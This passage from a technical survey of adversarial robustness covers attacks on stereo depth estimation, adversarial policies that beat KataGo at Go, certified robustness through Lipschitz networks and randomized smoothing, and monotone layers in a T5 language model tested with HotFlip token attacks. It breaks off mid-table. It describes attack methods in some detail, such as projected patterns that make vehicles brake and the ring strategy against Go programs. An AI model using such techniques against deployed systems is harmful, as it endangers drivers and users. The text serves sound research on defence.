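where C, the matching cost, measures how much pixel x in the left image differs from pixel x − d in the right one. The rule assumes that each patch of the left image has only one good match. This assumption lets the system measure the distance to objects of a kind it has never seen, because it doesn't need to recognize them.

A repeating pattern violates the assumption. If the pattern repeats every s pixels, then

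C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n

For the object at 20 m and a pattern with a 5-pixel period, disparities of 5, 10 and 15 pixels all fit about equally well. They correspond to distances of 40 m, 20 m and 13.3 m.

Five pixels at 20 m correspond to stripes that repeat every 10 cm. More generally, if a flat pattern facing the cameras repeats every p meters, a match that is n periods off gives

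apparent distance = Z × B/(B + np)

With stripes that repeat every 10 cm and a 20 cm baseline, a match one period off makes the object seem to be at either two thirds of its true distance or twice that distance. These ratios are the same at any distance, so driving closer doesn't remove the ambiguity, and stripes at 6 m can still seem to be at 4 m. A finer pattern causes a smaller depth error for each period of mismatch. If the stripes repeated every centimeter, an object at 20 m would seem to be at about 19 m.

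### Patterns on fences, cars and patches

Sara Rampazzi's group at the University of Florida and collaborators at two Japanese universities tested several sensors, traditional matching algorithms and AI models for this weakness. The university's announcement, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026), reports that all of them were vulnerable. A learned model could in principle use other evidence, such as the usual size of a car, but the models still misestimated depth when patterns repeated. In a driving test, the researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The perception system placed part of the vehicle far enough in front of its true position to trigger an automatic response such as braking.

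A striped fence or a row of evenly spaced objects can have the same effect without an attacker, so Rampazzi describes the weakness as a safety problem as well as a security problem. The announcement supports the claim that the weakness is widespread, but it gives no error rates, so it can't be used to estimate how often the weakness would cause an accident.

An attacker who controls only a small area may need more than plain repetition. In an example from *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7 m was still estimated to be 7.1 m away, probably because the surface around a small patch has unambiguous matches that help the model match the patch correctly. Leaving regular gaps between the repeats made the attack work on two learned models, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and on a commercial Intel RealSense camera. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025)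 searched for effective types of pattern instead of adjusting individual pixels, and its results also suggest that plain repetition may not be enough. Its road-test patch combined repeated blocks, sharp edges and a hollow structure. The researchers placed it 10 m in front of a vehicle with cameras 0.3 m apart and drove toward it.

Rampazzi's group also found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough, but whether a particular one works depends on its design and on the system that processes the images.

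Attackers can also cause false matches without stripes. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two light sources 9 m from a stereo camera. The depth algorithm paired one light in the left image with the other in the right image and falsely detected an object close to the camera. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) covered an entire vehicle with a texture optimized to make learned models blend the vehicle into the background. In a full driving system, this led to missed obstacles and faulty path planning.

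When a pattern repeats perfectly, the two images fit several distances equally well. Training on more examples, a common response to such failures, therefore cannot teach a model to find the right distance from the pattern alone. Rampazzi's group instead modified the matching algorithm to detect repeating patterns and avoid assigning them a wrong depth. They also altered the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, and tested both changes in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors.

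### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling all of them.

The Go program KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the search uses both to explore possible continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions examined for each move. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and by one estimate it is superhuman with 64 or more visits per move.

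Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's own network. The researchers could run that network on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker started with random weights and would have lost every game against the full program, so the researchers first trained it against an early, weaker version of KataGo. Each time its win rate passed a threshold, they moved it on to a stronger version, and later to versions that searched more.

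The first attacker exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It led KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind on points under the scoring rules for computer Go. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing early and trained a new attacker, which used about 14% as much computation as KataGo's training and found a different strategy.

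The new attacker builds a small group, which KataGo surrounds with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and fills its liberties, while KataGo plays elsewhere instead of saving the ring. KataGo typically puts its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes a game against a later version of KataGo in which the outline of the ring was visible by move 65 and a loose encirclement was complete by move 98, with over a hundred moves still to be played.

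Wang and colleagues tested the attack against KataGo with increasing amounts of search.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs. KataGo beats even the best professionals, so the attacker, KataGo and the amateurs form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Some researchers had expected such cycles to become rare among highly skilled Go players.

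The attacker is limited to legal moves rather than by a perturbation budget. The resulting positions are adversarial because KataGo misses a danger that amateurs can easily see. People can also carry out the attack, since it depends on a recognizable shape rather than an exact sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned it from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

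The attack also works on other programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it predicted their moves as if it were playing KataGo. These rates are low, but a player that loses to amateurs would normally win no games against either program. People have since used the strategy to beat both programs, as well as FineArt and Sai.

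### Counting liberties around a ring

All these programs used convolutional networks, although FineArt is closed-source and only probably did. David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation based on that architecture in the comments on *Go has been un-solved*, an online essay about the attack. A 3-by-3 filter passes information only between neighboring points, so a network needs many layers to connect distant parts of a group. A natural way to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone in each direction, adding each stone's own liberties along the way.

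Suppose 12 stones form a straight line and each has one liberty of its own. The running totals stop growing at the ends of the line. With enough layers, every stone adds its own liberty to the totals from both sides and gets 12, the right answer. If the same stones form a ring, there are no ends. After k layers, each stone has counted

1 + 2k

liberties. After 5 layers the count is 11, after 6 it is 13, and after 20 it is 41, because the same liberties have gone around the ring several times. A network that counted this way would treat a ring in serious danger as safe.

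The method works for any group without a large loop, including branching ones. Wu estimates that large rings of stones that aren't already safe occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network would gain little in training from learning a more complicated method. Tiny rings, such as those around a single empty point, are common and small enough for a few layers to recognize directly.

Wu supported the explanation by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. Breaking the ring consistently removed the error, even when the attacker's inner group remained surrounded. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also badly misjudged positions with rings. These tests show that the ring matters, but faulty methods other than the proposed one could also fail on rings. The simple explanation also omits KataGo's layers that pool information from the whole board. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation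 was broadly right.

Research into the network's internal calculations, called interpretability research, has narrowed down where the error arises but has not identified the counting method. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions, one with a ring and one without, that differed by one stone. The activity was fairly similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (separate maps of the board within a layer) differed strongly. The same channels had changed in a similar way in a version of the network trained on ring positions. This links those channels to the weakness but does not show what they compute. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of how Leela Zero reads a common capturing pattern called a ladder, mentions the ring attack as a promising target for later work.

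### A Go program without convolution

If convolution causes the weakness, replacing it should help. A vision transformer's attention links distant points directly, so information doesn't have to travel stone by stone. Wu did not know whether such a network would do better.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a 16-layer vision transformer through self-play, using a recipe similar to KataGo's. Given the same amount of search, it was weaker than KataGo. With 32,768 visits it played at about the level of the best humans, and it won two of three games against professionals.

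The transformer had the same weakness. The original attacker, trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against the transformer, it won 78% of games even when the transformer used 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings on boards as small as 11 by 11, where information has much less distance to cover.

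Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, though they allow that a much deeper transformer or a different architecture might not have the weakness. The experiment shows that a program can have the weakness without convolution. Convolutional networks may still miscount in the way Wu described, since a transformer could learn the same shortcut or fail on rings for another reason. But the result removes the main reason to expect a different architecture to solve the problem.

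Combining the two architectures gave a more encouraging result. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) used positions from the ring attack to test a network that combines convolution with attention. Tseng and colleagues report that it was more robust and stronger in ordinary play than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable.

### Training KataGo against the attack

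The other remedy is to train the program on more rings. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with rings, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against the same version at 4,096 visits. The attack still used a ring, formed slightly differently.

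Tseng and colleagues attacked versions that had more than twice as much of this training. They report that further training of the attacker, with 8% as much computation as the defense, raised its win rate from 0% to 92%. The new rings were larger and more oblong.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The latest attacker was the opponent in 18% of KataGo's training games, and the rest were self-play. With at least 16 visits, KataGo usually learned to beat the attacker it had just trained against, but a newly trained attacker could again exploit it. The last attacker won up to 90% of games, with 26% as much computation as the defended program.

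They then trained a separate attacker that had never played the intermediate versions. It used less than 5% as much computation as the defended program and also found a ring strategy. The table shows how well the attacks worked against each defense, including a rate from *Adversarial policies in Go* measured at 65,536 visits.

| Defended program | Attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
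| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

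The defenses had some effect. The separately trained attacker stopped improving at a win rate of 4% against 4,096 visits of search, whereas the original attack won 97% of its games against the undefended KataGo with that much search. The win rates can't be used to rank the defenses, because the attackers received different amounts of training and the transformer is a weaker player.

Attackers varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy, but KataGo did not transfer what it learned from one to another. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the 2024 results, Wu points out that the possible variations multiply quickly. A ring can be large or small, have more or fewer liberties, and surround a group that is alive, dead or undecided. Self-play covers comparable fights between ordinary groups reasonably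 well but seldom produces rings. The network doesn't transfer enough from the ordinary cases, and an attacker needs only one variation that still works.

### Self-play as the remaining suspect

Since convolution has been largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots. If it doesn't know how to attack a ring, it doesn't learn to defend one. In theory, some idealized forms of self-play converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but the attacks show that KataGo's training falls well short of that.

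The "gift" attack in the table supports this view, because it exploits another rare situation and has nothing to do with rings. Go's superko rule forbids moves that recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones, apparently expecting to capture one back, but the rule forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves the rule forbids, yet its predictions stayed the same when Wu changed the superko rule in these positions. *Beyond the Board* reports Wu's explanation that the rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and that the same shape is usually harmless in ordinary games. The mistake shows within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects a misjudged ring.

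A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* argued that architecture and self-play could both be at fault. If a network can't represent rings in general, it might learn to avoid them in one corner of the board, lose to an attacker that builds them in another, and forget the first lesson while learning the second. The nine-round experiment did not show this kind of forgetting. The final version of KataGo still beat all the earlier attackers, helped by training data that included games from every round, but it failed against new variations of the attack.

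Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computation. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them, so a faster way to generate varied attacks might eventually let training cover enough cases. They also suggest replacing ordinary self-play. One alternative, policy-space response oracles, trains each new player against a growing population of earlier ones. Another, DeepNash, trains directly toward a strategy that is hard to exploit and has worked in the board game Stratego. Training a Go program by either method and attacking it with rings would test whether self-play causes the vulnerability, just as using a transformer tested whether convolution did.

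## Robustness guaranteed by constraints on the network

KataGo's developers trained it against ring attacks, but attackers kept finding variations that still worked. Another approach is to constrain the network so that no perturbation of a specified kind can change its answer, even one that nobody has tried. The constraints in this section limit how far, or in which direction, the output can move. Equivariant layers also impose hard constraints, but those fix how the output responds to a rotation or shift.

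Some of these constraints give each input a certified radius, a distance within which the network's answer provably stays the same. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network answers correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas running attacks gives an upper bound.

### From a score gap to a certified radius

A classifier computes a score for each class and answers with the class that scores highest. Let F(x) be the list of scores for input x, and let L be its Lipschitz constant, so that

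‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂ for every x and δ

To change the answer, an attacker has to close the gap G between the top score and another one. The smallest change in the scores that does this lowers the top score by G/2 and raises the other by G/2, which moves the list a distance of G/√2. The input therefore has to move at least 1/L times as far:

certified radius = (top score − second score) / (√2 · L)

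If the two highest scores are 2.0 and 1.4 and L is 1, the certified radius is 0.6/1.41, or about 0.42. If L is 10, the radius is 0.042. Multiplying all the scores by 10 doesn't change the radius, because it multiplies L by 10 too.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) shows why a large gap is weak evidence of robustness when L is unknown. For one CIFAR-10 photograph, an ordinary 56-layer residual network had a gap of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph. Computing that radius takes a single run of the network, whereas exact verification of an ordinary ReLU network is NP-complete and therefore impractical for large networks.

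### Keeping every layer within the bound

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a linear layer with weight matrix W, the constant is the largest singular value of W, which is the largest factor by which W stretches any vector. The ReLU has a constant of 1.

For an ordinary network, this product can be far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate of its input and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave the input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 2 × 2 = 4. For ten such pairs, the product is about a million, which would shrink every certified radius by the same factor.

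Orthogonal matrices avoid this waste. They rotate or reflect vectors without changing their lengths, so a stack of them has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to train networks with such weights.

- A penalty in the loss. The quantity ‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix, is zero only if W is orthogonal. Because the penalty competes with the rest of the loss, the weights end up close to orthogonal, without a strict guarantee.
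- A formula inside the layer. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and the layer uses the matrix exponential exp(θ − θᵀ), which is always orthogonal. For a 2-by-2 matrix, the result is a rotation whose angle training can choose freely.
- A different training step. The weights start out orthogonal, and each update multiplies them by a small rotation instead of adding a correction.

Training also has to widen the gap between the correct class's score and the others, since a network can meet the constraint and still have certified radii close to zero. A common method subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score before computing the loss. To keep the loss low, the correct class's original score then has to exceed the others by enough to certify a radius of ε.

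Standard attention does not fit this scheme because it multiplies the input by itself, so its rate of change has no maximum, just as the slope of x² grows without limit. Researchers have built modified versions that have a Lipschitz constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) avoided both attention and ordinary convolution. They proved that a filter sliding over a single channel, with wrap-around borders, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Their network therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, in four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. It uses the third training method, with a fast approximation to the matrix exponential,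 and has up to 2 billion parameters, while most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

### Majority votes over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for any classifier, whatever its architecture. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of the input, runs the classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this majority answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

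R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. With two classes and σ = 0.5, R is about 0.64 for a 90% majority but only about 0.13 for a 60% majority.

The proof considers the worst classifier that could have produced the vote. For a given perturbation, that classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation. If 90% of the noisy copies are on the correct side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the input, or 0.64 when the standard deviation is 0.5. An attacker who moves the input by less than that leaves most of the copies on the correct side. Cohen and colleagues showed that the two probabilities alone cannot guarantee a larger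 radius.

Smoothing also imposes a Lipschitz constraint. For any original classifier, Φ⁻¹ of the probability of each answer changes by at most 1/σ per unit of change in the input. Brau and colleagues show that the formula for R follows from this limit.

In practice, nobody can compute the probabilities exactly, so researchers count votes among, for example, 10,000 noisy copies and use an estimate of p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. Even if every vote agrees, this estimate is only 0.001^(1/10,000), or about 0.9993, so the certified radius cannot exceed about 3.2σ.

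This sampling is slow. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) needed 14 seconds on one graphics card to certify a small photograph by the standard method. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying the 50,000 test photographs of ImageNet, with 100,000 copies per image, takes over 1,500 hours of graphics card time.

### Certified accuracy and clean accuracy

Hu and colleagues achieved the best results for Lipschitz networks on small photographs. Radii are measured in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

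| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

The training sets for the two CIFAR datasets included extra images from an image generator. Brau and colleagues cite a finding that doubling the training set adds about 5% to these networks' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. They also cite a proof that residual ReLU networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can approximate any single-output function with the same constant, so the constraint need not rule out further gains.

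On the full ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' network reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. A version trained for a radius of 1.0 reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy.

Smoothing does much better on ImageNet, partly because it can use a strong pretrained classifier. In a common design, an image generator removes most of the noise from each noisy copy of the image before the classifier labels it. Sun and colleagues tested this design with two fixed noise levels, then with a second smoothed network that chooses the noise level for each image.

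| Noise level | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| σ = 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Chosen per image | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

More noise extends the guarantee to larger radii but hides details that the classifier needs. The first row shows 0% because sampling cannot certify a radius above 3.2σ, which is 1.6 when σ is 0.5. Choosing the noise level per image does fairly well at every radius, though at each radius one of the fixed levels does better. The guarantee still holds because the system also certifies the choice of noise level and reports the smaller of the two radii.

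*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports 64% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 and 79% clean accuracy, compared with the 37% and 57% that Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019. Its method trains the classifier on images for which the noise removal works especially badly. The test used only 100 photographs, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 9 points.

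Classifiers with these guarantees are still less accurate on clean inputs. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT large, the type of classifier that Sun and colleagues smoothed, classifies 88.6% of ImageNet images correctly without smoothing.

The two methods are closer on CIFAR-10. The 2025 smoothing method that trains on badly denoised images reaches 69.6% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 and 62.8% at 0.5, with 75.2% clean accuracy. The Lipschitz network has similar certified accuracy at the smaller radii and much higher clean accuracy. It also needs only one run per image, and its guarantee has no sampling error.

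### False certificates from rounding and estimation

A Lipschitz certificate assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found inputs with false certificates, even though a formally verified program had computed those certificates in exact arithmetic. They were false because the program's proof applied to the ideal network and didn't account for rounding when the network ran. An attacker who controls the weights can exploit this to get false certificates for ordinary test images at standard perturbation budgets. To fix this, Murray calculates how far rounding can move the scores and allows for it in the certificate.

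An estimate of L can also be too low. The usual method for finding a matrix's largest singular value approaches it from below, so stopping early underestimates L. If the true constant is 1.25 and the estimate is 1, every certified radius is 25% too large. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in a widely used certifier. The certifier certified a model as robust on 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance.

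### Outputs that can only move one way

Monotonicity restricts the direction in which an output can move. A function f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′)

where x ≤ x′ means that no entry of x is larger than the matching entry of x′. Raising an input can therefore never lower the output. A network is monotone if all its weights are zero or positive and its activation functions never decrease, because each layer then preserves the order.

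Biggio and colleagues fooled keyword-based detectors by adding keywords to malicious PDF files. An attack that only adds keywords can't work if the detector's maliciousness score never falls when a keyword count rises. But this constraint also prevents the detector from treating any keyword as a sign that a file is harmless, which may make it less accurate.

Monotonicity also makes the worst case easy to find. If an attacker can change each input number by up to ε, the output is lowest when every number is reduced by ε, so a single calculation replaces a search. The worst case can still be severe. The function 1,000x is monotone, but its output falls by 10 when x falls by 0.01.

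### A partly monotone language model

In *Monotonicity as an Architectural Bias for Robust Language Models*, Cooper, Nadali and colleagues (2026) applied a monotonicity constraint to part of T5-small, a transformer with about 60 million parameters. They constrained only the feed-forward layers, which sit between the attention layers, process each token separately, and hold about 40% of the parameters. Language models had long been thought too complex for such a constraint.

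Each constrained layer first uses a fixed matrix to convert a token's internal representation into a list of scores, s. The scores measure chosen aspects of meaning, such as how serious a stated risk is. The layer then updates them to

s + g(s)

where g is a small network with no negative weights. To keep each weight W positive, training adjusts an unrestricted number V and the network uses W = log(1 + eⱽ). Raising any of the scores that enter the layer can then never lower any of the scores that leave it.

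Cooper and colleagues fine-tuned this model and an unconstrained copy to summarize news articles. They attacked both, along with the original pretrained model, with HotFlip, which uses gradients to choose and replace up to five tokens in an article. They tested 100 articles and counted an attack as successful if it worsened the result by more than 10%.

| Model | Attack success | Average increase in loss | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) |
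|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 69% | 0.42 | 26.6 |
| Fine-tuned | 63% | 0.35 | 25.0 |
| Fine-tuned, monotone layers | 19% | 0.14 | 24.2 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a reference summary's wording appears, in the same order, in the model's summary. The constraint lowered the score by 0.8 points, or about 3%, and the drop was similar on a second collection of articles. The 63% is a fairer comparison for the 19% than the pretrained model's 69%, which the paper's abstract uses, because both fine-tuned models had the same training.

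The definition of success is not entirely clear, because the paper defines the 10% threshold by ROUGE-L in one place and by the loss in another. The reported averages fit the loss, since 0.35 is about 16% of the fine-tuned model's final loss of 2.21. A 10% rise in the loss may hardly affect the summary. Cooper and colleagues also tried adding the same short string of tokens to every article, but this raised the loss by less than 1% in all three models, so the result is weak evidence of their relative robustness. The paper discusses jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, but both attacks targeted summaries.

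The constraint does not make the whole model monotone, and it provides no certified radius. Cooper and colleagues deliberately leave attention unconstrained so that a word such as "not" can still reverse the meaning of a sentence. As a result, adding a warning to the text can still lower the scores that reach a feed-forward layer, and the layer will then preserve the lower ranking.

They explain the gain by arguing that units in the monotone layers tend to reach a flat part of their activation function, which weakens the gradients that HotFlip follows. If so, HotFlip may miss attacks that would still work. Flat scores also made neural networks look safer against the first attack by Biggio and colleagues, until a better search succeeded much more often. An attack that doesn't depend on gradients would show how much of the improvement is real.

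### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Limiting the Lipschitz constant makes it harder for a network to fit its training data, especially if some labels are wrong. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a lower limit on the number of parameters this takes, known as the law of robustness. For n training examples with d numbers each, any model with p parameters that fits noisy labels more closely than the noise should allow has, up to constants and logarithmic factors,

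L ≥ √(nd/p)

A model needs roughly n parameters to fit labels for n examples of d numbers each. To also keep its Lipschitz constant small as n and d grow, it needs roughly nd parameters. With 50,000 examples of 3,000 numbers each, that is 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. A model with 1.5 million parameters could fit the data, but its Lipschitz constant would be at least about 10.

The law has three main assumptions: the labels contain noise, the model's parameters are not extremely large and its output varies smoothly with them, and the inputs satisfy a condition called isoperimetry. Under isoperimetry, a function with a small Lipschitz constant stays close to its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data satisfy this condition.

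The proof compares the number of functions a model can represent with the chance that any one of them fits random noise in the labels. That chance is only about e^(−nd/L²), because a function that stays close to its average can hardly follow the noise. A model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinct functions, so for one of them to fit the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

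The result depends heavily on isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without it, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The original law concerns models that predict numbers, but *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers also need far more parameters than fitting the data requires.

Even where the law applies, enough parameters make a smooth fit possible but do not guarantee that training will find it. The two-layer networks that Frei and colleagues studied stayed fragile at any width. A network that fits the training data smoothly may still be inaccurate on new data under attack. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection between smoothness and accuracy under attack as an open problem, and *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of it.

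More and colleagues measure squared error when an attacker can move each input by up to ρ. On the training data, this error is at most

(√(ordinary training error) + Lρ)²

On new data, no model can have an average error below the noise variance. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25, the ordinary training error is 0.04, L is 1 and ρ is 0.1. The error under attack is then at most (0.2 + 0.1)² = 0.09 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data. A smooth model that has memorized noise can therefore look robust on its training examples and do much worse on others.

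More and colleagues then used this gap to derive a lower limit on L for any distribution of inputs. For all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the limit was of order n^(1/d), the same as without an attacker. This limit is very weak in high dimensions, and for the example with 50,000 inputs of 3,000 numbers, n^(1/d) is about 1.004. When they considered only functions with a small error, the limit also depended on ρ.

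### Perturbations outside the guarantee

A certificate covers only the changes it was written for, so the choice of norm can matter a lot. An ℓ2 radius of 1.0 covers a change to one pixel from black to white, or to 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness steps out of 255. But changing all 150,528 numbers in a 224 by 224 color photograph by 8 steps, the usual ℓ∞ budget for CIFAR-10, gives an ℓ2 norm of about 12. If the attacker changes every number equally, a radius of 1.0 covers less than one brightness step. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests an ℓ2 certificate with ℓ∞ attacks and notes that the failure of these attacks does not prove that the certificate covers every ℓ∞ attack.

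Small movements of an object can also fall outside the certified radius. Moving a white dot on a black background by one pixel changes the image by 1.41 in the ℓ2 norm, more than most of these certificates cover.

For text, researchers have certified Lipschitz networks against a limited number of edits to the input's tokens. A certificate for two edits covers a misspelled or deleted word, but not a paraphrase that differs in ten places.

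A certificate guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, not that it is right. If a network confidently mistakes a cat for a dog, a large certified radius means that it will make the same mistake on every image within that radius.

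## Inducing a bias through training data and the training objective

A designer can build rotation symmetry or a Lipschitz constant into a network's layers because both have exact mathematical definitions. Other preferences, such as judging objects by their outlines or expecting phrases to nest inside one another, are hard to write as a formula. A designer can teach these by choosing the training examples or changing the quantity that training minimizes. Training does not guarantee these preferences, and the network may learn different ones from those the designer intended.

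### Altered copies of the training data

The simplest method is data augmentation, in which the designer adds altered copies of each example under the same label. Shifted, recolored or noisy copies of a photograph train the network to give the same answer despite these changes. Geirhos and colleagues greatly increased shape bias in this way by using repainted photographs.

Training on random noise prepares a model poorly for changes chosen by an attacker. Suppose a linear classifier has 784 inputs and all its weights have size m. If noise moves each input up or down by ε at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically shifts by √784 × εm = 28εm. An attacker who chooses the directions shifts it by 784εm. Random noise would have to be 28 times as large to have the same effect, which for an attack budget of 8/255 is almost 90% of the brightness range.

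Noise does help against much smaller attacks. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained a 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34) on ImageNet with noise added to about half of the images. Its accuracy on clean images was 74.4%, compared with 73.9% without noise, and it also resisted PGD better at budgets of up to 1/255, which is one brightness step.

### Distillation from a teacher

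In distillation, a student network learns to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities, which contain more information than a label. If the teacher assigns a photograph a probability of 70% for wolf, 25% for husky and almost zero for snowplow, the student learns which categories the teacher treats as similar. If the teacher relies on outlines, the student can learn similarities based on outlines.

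Kihara and colleagues took their teacher from research on event cameras, which record only changes in brightness at each pixel. Edges show up in these recordings more reliably than texture does, and color is missing. Other researchers had made the recordings by showing ImageNet photographs on a monitor, so each recording has a matching photograph. During training, the teacher receives the recording and the student receives the photograph. The student minimizes

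0.8 × (loss on the correct label) + 0.2 × 3² × (divergence from the teacher's probabilities)

The 3 is a temperature that flattens both networks' probabilities so that the less likely categories count for more. Flattening also shrinks the gradients, and the factor 3² compensates.

The student's shape-bias score rose from 0.212 to 0.375, and the student recognized more sketches and recolored photographs. Its clean accuracy fell from 73.9% to 69.7%, partly because the teacher was right on only 48.4% of the recordings.

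Kihara and colleagues tested the method on five architectures against FGSM and PGD attacks with budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255 and 1/255. The student did better than the ordinary network in 19 of the 30 settings. Ten of the 11 exceptions involved the two largest networks, and the worst was a loss of 20.7 percentage points. They did not try larger budgets or AutoAttack.

Even these gains depended on a weak baseline. When the researchers retrained ResNet-34 for longer and with stronger augmentation, the ordinary network averaged 16.7% accuracy under PGD and the student 16.3%. The ordinary network was 6 points ahead under FGSM, but the student kept its advantage on sketches and recolored photographs.

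The original experiments also compared distillation with other ways of training ResNet-34. The PGD score in the table is the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, up to a budget of 1/255, and higher is better.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Shape bias | PGD score | Accuracy on recolored photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
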